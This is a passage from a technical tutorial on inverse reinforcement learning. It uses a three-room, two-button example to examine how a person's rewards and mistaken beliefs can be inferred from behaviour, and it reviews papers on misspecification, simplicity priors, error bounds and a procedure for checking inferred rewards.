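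Estimating the policy takes more work when the task has a deadline. Cao and colleagues point out that the analyst then has to observe many runs up to the deadline, whereas a single long record is enough when there is no deadline.

### When the beliefs may differ in every environment

All these results assume the analyst knows what the person believes in each environment. Amin and Singh's gambles, for instance, require the person to know the odds. Suppose a state is worth 0.5 to someone who thinks the chance of reaching the best state is 0.1 lower than it really is. They are indifferent between that state and the gamble when the real chance is 0.6, so the experimenter records a value of 0.6.

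More environments don't help if the analyst knows nothing about the agent's beliefs in any of them. The span condition from the last section applies separately in each environment, so a single state-only reward with a large enough span explains any finite set of policies that give every action a positive probability. In the three rooms, the rewards (0, 4, 0), (4, 0, 0) and (0, −4, 0) each explain every policy whose largest action probability is at most e² ≈ 7.4 times its smallest. Each new environment with three rooms and two buttons adds 3 observed probabilities, but also 12 unknown dimensions of belief.

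The simplest remedy is to assume that the person has accurate beliefs in every environment, so that all the theorems above apply. This assumption is more plausible if the person has had time to practise in each one.

A weaker assumption is that the person makes the same mistake everywhere, such as always confusing the two buttons. Suppose the person with the true-ring reward also acts in a second environment, where R works as in the ring but L does nothing, and they know this. They press R there with probabilities 0.815, 0.809 and 0.051 in the three states. An analyst who thinks they confuse the buttons in both environments can explain each policy with a state-only reward, but needs (0.405, −1.540, −3.989) for the first and (0.186, −1.307, −5.517) for the second. These rewards don't differ by a constant, so no single state-only reward explains both policies, and the analyst can reject the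 hypothesis that the person confuses the buttons in both environments.

The test cannot exclude the confusion if the reward may also depend on the button, because one reward then explains both policies under it. A third environment would raise the number of conditions from one to four and generally exclude the confusion. The test is also weak if the person has only mild preferences, because their choices are then close to random in every environment.

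A deadline provides several policies based on the same mistake, if the person's beliefs don't change as it approaches. Under each assumed T, the change in log-odds between the last two periods must equal γΔT(a)v/λ for some v. This imposes n(m − 2) + 1 conditions on T, the same number as a state-only reward, even though the reward may now depend on the action. For example, someone who thinks the buttons do nothing would not change their behaviour as the deadline approached.

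Earlier presses can show whether the person has the buttons backwards, but the last two can't, because reversing the sign of a state-only reward compensates for the swap. Far from the deadline, a person with swapped beliefs and the matching reward behaves like the person who knows the ring. But one press before the end, the person with swapped beliefs presses R with probability 0.227, 0.900 and 0.274 instead of 0.179, 0.907 and 0.319. Seeing the difference reliably would take a few hundred runs.

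*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* allows for demonstrators who are slightly mistaken about the goal, or who act more randomly or less randomly than the analyst assumes. The proof for such demonstrators requires a single substitute reward, close to the true one, that explains their behaviour in every environment. A person with a false belief may seem to have a different reward in each environment, as in the example of the confused buttons, so the guarantee doesn't generally cover false beliefs.

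### Telling the person how the buttons work

An analyst can also change a person's beliefs without changing the environment. Suppose the analyst tells the person in the three rooms how the buttons are really wired, and the person believes it. If they already knew this, their policy stays the same, whatever their reward. If they thought the buttons were swapped and their reward depends only on the room, they value each room as before but now use the other button to get there, so the probabilities of R become 3/4, 1/7 and 2/3.

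These are the same two policies as in the rewiring example, but here the person's reward is highest in room 0 instead of room 2. The rewards differ because the person's belief changed from the true ring to the swapped one in that example, and changes from the swapped ring to the true one here. After the correction, the share of their presses made in room 0 rises from 20% to 44%, and the share in room 2, their least favourite, falls from 45% to 17%. If the analyst is only deciding between these two explanations, six or seven presses after the correction typically shift the odds by a factor of about 100.

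The correction also distinguishes between the other beliefs that explained the original policy with a state-only reward. The table gives the probabilities of R after the person learns the true wiring.

| What the person believed before | Room 0 | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True ring | 0.250 | 0.857 | 0.333 |
| Swapped buttons | 0.750 | 0.143 | 0.667 |
| R leads down, L does nothing | 0.274 | 0.392 | 0.805 |
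| R does nothing, L leads up | 0.742 | 0.456 | 0.293 |
| True ring, then a random room 1/4 of the time | 0.208 | 0.906 | 0.284 |
| True ring, but half of all presses do nothing | 0.189 | 0.924 | 0.261 |

Because the analyst now knows T, the new policy determines a state-only reward up to a constant. The old policy then gives information about what the person used to believe, as in the tasks with known rewards. But if the person doubts what they are told, the analyst no longer knows T, and the reward (0, 4, 0) explains both policies.

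If the reward may depend on the button, a change in the policy still shows that the earlier belief was wrong. An unchanged policy is weaker evidence that the belief was right, because the reward log π fits under every belief. By Theorem 2, if a person had thought the buttons were swapped, log π is the only reward, up to a constant, under which correcting them would not change their policy. Under the swapped-button reward from the first table of rewards, which depends on both room and button, the correction would change the probabilities of R to 0.054, 0.995 and 0.078.

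## Fitting rewards and beliefs together and judging the result

An analyst often has only one record of states, actions and next states, and can't correct the person's beliefs, change the wiring or set a deadline. Some methods estimate the reward r and the believed transitions T together from such a record. These methods always return an answer, but many pairs (r, T) explain the actions equally well, so the choice between them must depend on something other than the actions.

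### Adding the observed transitions to the likelihood

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, posed the problem with three unknowns: the reward r, the demonstrator's beliefs T and the actual transitions P. Their method maximizes the log-likelihood of the record,

Σ log π(a|s) + Σ log P(s′|s,a),

where both sums run over the recorded steps and π is the soft-optimal policy for r and T. At each step of the search, the method solves the soft Bellman equation, works out how Q responds to each parameter and moves the parameters uphill.

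T affects only the first sum, and P only the second. Suppose T has its own parameters and the reward can be any r(s,a). For every T, the inversion formula then supplies a reward that reproduces the observed frequencies, so the first sum has the same maximum whichever T is chosen. The observed transitions therefore determine P but provide no information about T.

In their experiment, Herman and colleagues assumed an expert who knows the environment and set T = P, so that both sums inform a single transition model. A simulated agent crossed a satellite image divided into squares to reach a goal. It could move in four directions or stay put. On open ground a move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went to the left or right of the intended direction. In forest it succeeded with probability 0.3. The reward was a weighted sum of the square's brightness and an indicator for the goal, and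 the discount factor was 0.99.

The method had to estimate only two reward weights and nine sets of five outcome probabilities, one for each direction in each terrain and one for staying. That makes 38 free numbers, fewer than the 40 independent action probabilities that ten squares supply. Under these restrictions, the actions carry information about the transitions. A detour around the forest may be evidence that moves often fail there, even if the record contains few forest moves. The agent may instead dislike dark squares, but the analyst can separate the two explanations because the same brightness weight and outcome probabilities apply across the whole image.

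The method estimated the transitions more accurately than counting them did, and it needed fewer demonstrations than two earlier methods to predict new trajectories well. It also predicted behaviour better on a second satellite image. These results don't show whether the method can detect a false belief, because the agent had no false beliefs and the method assumed as much. Herman and colleagues left differences between the expert's beliefs and the real transitions for later work.

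### A prior that favours accurate beliefs

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let T differ from P but penalize the difference. They maximize the average over the record of

log π(a|s) + w log T(s′|s,a).

The second term favors beliefs that would have predicted the observed next states. The weight w expresses how accurate the analyst expects the person's beliefs to be. Wei and colleagues call this term a prior and say it reduces the ambiguity between rewards and beliefs "to some extent".

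If the reward can be any r(s,a), the first term reaches the same maximum for every T. The second term alone then determines the best T for any positive w, and that T matches the observed transition frequencies. In the three rooms, the method would return the true ring even if the person thought the buttons were swapped. The n values of v would remain free.

Without the second term, a prior on rewards could determine T instead. Suppose the analyst treats the six rewards as independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The smallest mean squares from the earlier comparison were 0.386 for the true ring and 0.346 for swapped buttons. The prior density of the best reward is therefore exp(6 × (0.386 − 0.346)/2) ≈ 1.13 times as high for swapped buttons as for the true ring. The most probable pair would have the buttons swapped, although the actions provide no evidence for this.

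When the reward is restricted, the size of w matters. Suppose the reward depends only on the room and the person presses R 30% of the time in room 0 instead of 25%. Under the true ring, the log-odds should sum to zero, but they sum to log(9/7) ≈ 0.251, so the true ring can't fit exactly. The analyst could improve the fit by assuming the person believes that R in room 0 sometimes leads to room 2 instead of room 1. We can work out when the method does this:

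1. The variance of the sum of log-odds in a record of 1,000 presses is about 0.0571, or 57.1 per press. Moving the predicted sum slightly towards 0.251 therefore raises the average log-likelihood of the actions by 0.251/57.1 ≈ 0.0044 per unit.
2. A believed probability q of landing in room 2 moves the predicted sum by about 0.95q, so the gain is about 0.0042q.
3. R in room 0 accounts for 6% of all presses, and the person really lands in room 1 each time. The second term therefore falls by about 0.06wq.
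4. The two are equal when w ≈ 0.07. Other small departures from the ring gain less for the same cost.

With w above 0.07, the method returns the true ring and fits the actions slightly less well. More data would not change this, because both terms are averages over the same record, whereas an ordinary prior would lose influence as the record grew. So if the person has a false belief of this kind, an analyst who sets w = 1 will never find it. With a much smaller w, the method could return a false belief when the actions reflect only sampling error or a dislike of one button.

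Wei and colleagues compared values of the weight w in a 5-by-5 grid, where an expert walked from the lower left corner to a goal in the upper right. They used 100 trajectories of 50 steps each and a discount factor of 0.7. They expressed the reward as the logarithm of a target probability, whose true value was 1 at the goal. The estimates of this probability at the goal were 0.21 for w = 0.001, 0.43 for w = 0.5 and 0.41 for w = 10. A two-stage method, which estimated the transitions first and then the reward, gave 0.36. With w = 0.001, the estimated beliefs included many impossible diagonal moves, most of them towards the goal. These optimistic beliefs raise the action likelihood by making the expert's actions look better.

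In a second test, on three simulated walking and running robots with three datasets each, Wei and colleagues set w = 100. The two versions of their method outperformed the other methods in 6 of 9 settings. These scores measure how well the learned policy controls the robot, not whether T matches anyone's beliefs. With a large w, the fitted T has unfavourable transitions wherever the record has no data, which protects the learned policy from unwarranted optimism. An analyst therefore shouldn't read that part of T as the demonstrator's beliefs. They leave finding suitable priors for people with biased beliefs to future work.

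### Why simplicity doesn't choose the pair

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we can't choose between explanations of behaviour just by preferring the simplest. They split an explanation into a reward R and a planner p, which is any rule that turns rewards into policies. A planner can include false beliefs, short-sightedness or any other bias. Without restrictions on the planner, every reward fits any observed policy, because some planner ignores the reward and always produces that policy.

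They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. For a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, they point out three degenerate explanations:

- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces the observed policy whatever the reward.
- The reward is 1 for the observed action and 0 for any other, and the planner takes the action with the largest immediate reward.
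- The reward is −1 for the observed action and 0 for any other, and the planner takes the action with the smallest immediate reward.

The three degenerate explanations are nearly as simple as any explanation can be. If planner p and reward R are the simplest pair that fits, running p on R outputs the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three. Each is therefore longer than the simplest explanation by at most those extra lines. Similarly, if p and R fit, so do −R and a planner that reverses the sign of its input before applying p, and this pair is only slightly longer. Simplicity therefore doesn't distinguish what a person wants from what they want to avoid.

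The argument also applies to soft-optimal behaviour, where T is the only unknown part of the planner. The reward λ log π replaces the degenerate rewards, and a short program can compute it from the policy. The analyst can pair this reward with the belief that actions change nothing, which also has a short description. If the reward must depend on the state alone, λ log π is usually excluded, but when there are two actions, a short program can still swap their consequences and compute the matching reward. In the three-room example, "R leads up" and "R leads down" are equally short descriptions.

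One objection, which Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, is that the right explanation could be the shortest in a programming language designed for the purpose. They assume a "reasonable" language, in which the extra lines of code are short. But even a short addition can matter, because a prior based on program length halves the probability for every extra bit, so ten more bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024. The proof shows that the degenerate explanations are nearly as simple as the simplest one, but it doesn't show that they are simpler than the right one.

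They rely for that on a conjecture that any reasonable account of a human's biases is much more complex than the policy alone requires. Their evidence is informal. An account of biases has to include, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number sways someone's bids for chocolate and for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures and people, and one person may change their mind. The conjecture is plausible for human behaviour in general, but less so for someone with a single false belief about two buttons.

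Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that analysts need "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable reward or planner, and that no observation of behaviour can supply them. They infer that people share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes. Another response is to learn the planner separately from the reward, for example on tasks with known rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that the impossibility results concern learning both at once from a single stream of data. It adds that Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and reward in two steps in 2019 and met significant practical difficulties.

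### How much damage a wrong transition model does

If the analyst has to assume a T, it helps to know how much a small mistake matters. Suppose first that the analyst knows v. The person believes T, but the analyst assumes P. As we saw, the inferred reward then differs from the true one by

γ Σₛ′ (T(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)) v(s′).

The total-variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It equals the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Moving a probability δ between states changes the expected value of v by at most δ span(v), so the error in the reward is at most

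γ δ span(v).

The error reaches this bound in one case from the first table of rewards. With v = (0, log 4, log 36), the span is 3.584. Swapping the buttons moves all the probability, so the bound is 0.5 × 1 × 3.584 = 1.792. The reward for R in room 1 is −0.560 under the true ring and 1.232 under swapped buttons, a difference of exactly 1.792. If the analyst is wrong about only 1% of the probability, the error is at most 0.018.

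The bound grows as people care more about the future. The soft Bellman equation implies that span(v) is at most span(r)/(1 − γ), so the error can be as large as γδ/(1 − γ) times the span of the reward. The factor γ/(1 − γ) is 1 when the discount factor γ is 0.5 and 99 when it is 0.99.

Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two rewards by how differently the rewards rank policies. They first remove potential shaping and any redistribution of reward across possible next states that leaves its expected value unchanged. They then rescale both rewards to length 1 and take half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies the same way, and at most 1. At a distance of 0.5, the rescaled rewards are 60 degrees apart.

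Their Theorem 5 shows that if the assumed transitions differ at all from those the person believes in, the analyst can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. This holds whether the person's behaviour is strictly optimal, a softmax of ordinary Q values, or soft-optimal.

The theorem doesn't contradict the bound, because the analyst doesn't know v, and nothing limits its span. Suppose the person believes in the true ring but thinks that one press in 100 leaves them where they are. For any v, the inversion formula gives a reward they might have. Removing the potential shaping for the true ring with h = 0.99v leaves log π(a|s) + 0.005 v(s). An analyst who assumes the true ring infers log π, up to shaping, and misses the term 0.005 v(s). With v = (0, log 4, log 36), this term is at most 0.018. But with v = (10,000, 0, 0), it adds 50 to the reward in room 0, and the analyst gets the person's preferences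 badly wrong. A robot that plans with log π in the true ring leaves room 0 and then alternates between rooms 1 and 2, but the person's reward favours returning to room 0 as often as possible.

A person with this v must have a peculiar reward. They get about 9,950 for being in room 0 and lose about 4,950 for each press intended to take them there. These amounts almost cancel under their slightly wrong beliefs, so they behave like someone with mild preferences. The analyst can't rule out such a reward from the policy alone.

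The proof of Theorem 5 uses rewards that may also depend on the next state, which makes such cancellation even easier. Suppose the same person receives k whenever L takes them out of room 1 and loses 99k whenever it fails. They think the expected value of this reward is 0.99k − 0.01 × 99k = 0, so it doesn't affect their choices. In reality L always works, so they receive k each time, and k can be as large as we like.

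### Restrictions that limit the damage

Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible rewards might avoid their result, but warn that the true reward must belong to the restricted set. An anchor action with a known reward does avoid it. Let v_T and v_P be the value functions that the anchor gives under the person's beliefs and under the analyst's assumption. The two equations for v have the same known terms, and subtracting them gives

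(I − γT(a₀))(v_T − v_P) = γ(T(a₀) − P(a₀)) v_P.

Each entry on the right is at most γδ span(v_P), where δ is now the largest total-variation distance for any state and action. Solving for v_T − v_P magnifies this by at most 1/(1 − γ). The inversion formula then limits the error in any reward to

2γδ span(v_P)/(1 − γ).

The analyst can calculate everything in this bound except δ. In the three rooms with L as the anchor, the span of v_P is 1.388, so if the person thinks 1% of presses fail, the error is at most 0.028. Solving the equations with those beliefs gives an actual error of at most 0.003. The distance that Skalse and Abate use also goes to zero as δ does in this class, since no anchored reward except zero is pure potential shaping. But for a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 198δ span(v_P), which is useless unless δ is tiny. The bound also assumes that the anchor is right.

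A state-only reward similarly limits the damage if the policy determines it up to a constant under the assumed model, because v then has no large free component that a small error in T could mask. Such rewards still fail one of the paper's formal conditions for robustness, because a slight change in the beliefs usually produces a policy that no state-only reward explains exactly under the original model.

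Capping the size of the rewards limits the absolute error, but that isn't enough because the distance between rewards ignores scale. If a person presses both buttons almost equally often, the analyst infers only weak preferences, and even a small error can outweigh them.

Skalse and Abate prove that a slightly wrong discount factor can distort the inferred reward as much as a slightly wrong T. A wrong temperature is harmless by their measure because it only rescales λ log π. Sampling error in the policy can also be serious, since two people who both press two buttons almost equally often may have opposite preferences.

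These are worst cases over all possible rewards, and a typical error may be much smaller. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues that used several models from behavioural psychology. Wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

### Predictions that every fitting reward shares

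An analyst who can't determine a person's reward may still be able to predict what that person will do. Rawat and Rust credit Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026) with showing that some predictions about changed circumstances are identified even when rewards, beliefs and the discount factor are not. For a given transition model T, potential shaping shows which predictions can be identified in this way.

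If an analyst adds a known payment to the reward and the transitions stay the same, all the rewards that fitted before predict the same new policy, because they still differ only by potential shaping. The same is true if the analyst removes an action. To predict the policy after adding the payment, the analyst can take λ log π as the reward, add the payment and solve the soft Bellman equation under T.

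For example, someone offers the person in the three rooms a payment of 1 for every press of R in room 0. The table gives the predicted probabilities of R.

| Assumed belief | Room 0 | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the payment, any belief | 0.250 | 0.857 | 0.333 |
| True ring | 0.472 | 0.837 | 0.371 |
| Swapped buttons | 0.473 | 0.873 | 0.306 |
| Buttons do nothing | 0.475 | 0.857 | 0.333 |

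The prediction for room 0 hardly depends on the belief. In the other two rooms, the payment makes the person more likely to press whichever button they think leads to room 0. In those rooms, the predicted change under the swapped-button belief is therefore the opposite of the one under the true ring.

The predicted response to a one-time surprise payment doesn't depend on T. The payment doesn't change later rewards, so the log-odds of the paid action rise by the payment divided by λ. If the person in room 0 is offered such a payment of 1 for pressing R, they press it with probability e/(e + 3) ≈ 0.475 whatever they believe.

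Predictions about new transitions are much less secure. If the reward can be any r(s,a), then λ log π fits the observed policy π and predicts that same policy under any new transitions. So the only prediction that all fitting rewards could share is that the person will behave as before. An analyst who predicts a change in behaviour has used a restriction on the reward, an anchor or data from another environment.

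### A procedure for checking an inferred reward

Since a good fit can't confirm T, an analyst should compare what rival models predict. Held-out data from the same environment don't help, because every pair that reproduces the policy predicts them equally well. The following procedure uses the results so far:

1. Before looking at the policy, list the transition models that the person might plausibly believe. Include the actual transitions, likely confusions and, if possible, what people say when asked.
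2. Refit the reward under each model with the same restrictions. Reject a model only if it fails a test that the restrictions made it possible to fail, such as the cycle test for state-only rewards, and allow for sampling error.
3. For each remaining model, compute the predictions or decisions for which the reward is needed, and report their range.
4. Change one restriction at a time. Anchor a different action, allow a fixed cost for each button, or vary the discount factor or the weight w. If an answer changes, report which restriction produced it.
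5. Change each T slightly, for example by letting 1% of presses fail. With an anchor, compare the result with the error bound.
6. Find an observation about which the remaining models disagree, and collect it if possible.

In the three-room example, R's reward relative to L's in room 2 ranges from −1.184 to 0.001 across the two anchors and two beliefs compared earlier. The analyst should therefore report that whether the person likes R or L better there, apart from where the buttons lead, depends on both the anchor and the assumed belief.

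The effect of the repeated payment on choices in room 0 is safer to predict, because the prediction is between 0.472 and 0.475 under all three beliefs, with no restriction on the reward. The payment also provides the observation for step 6. If the only candidates are the true ring and the swapped buttons, about 800 presses after the payment begins would typically shift the odds between them by a factor of 100. This comparison works even if the reward can be any r(s,a), provided the person understands the offer and keeps the same beliefs about the buttons.
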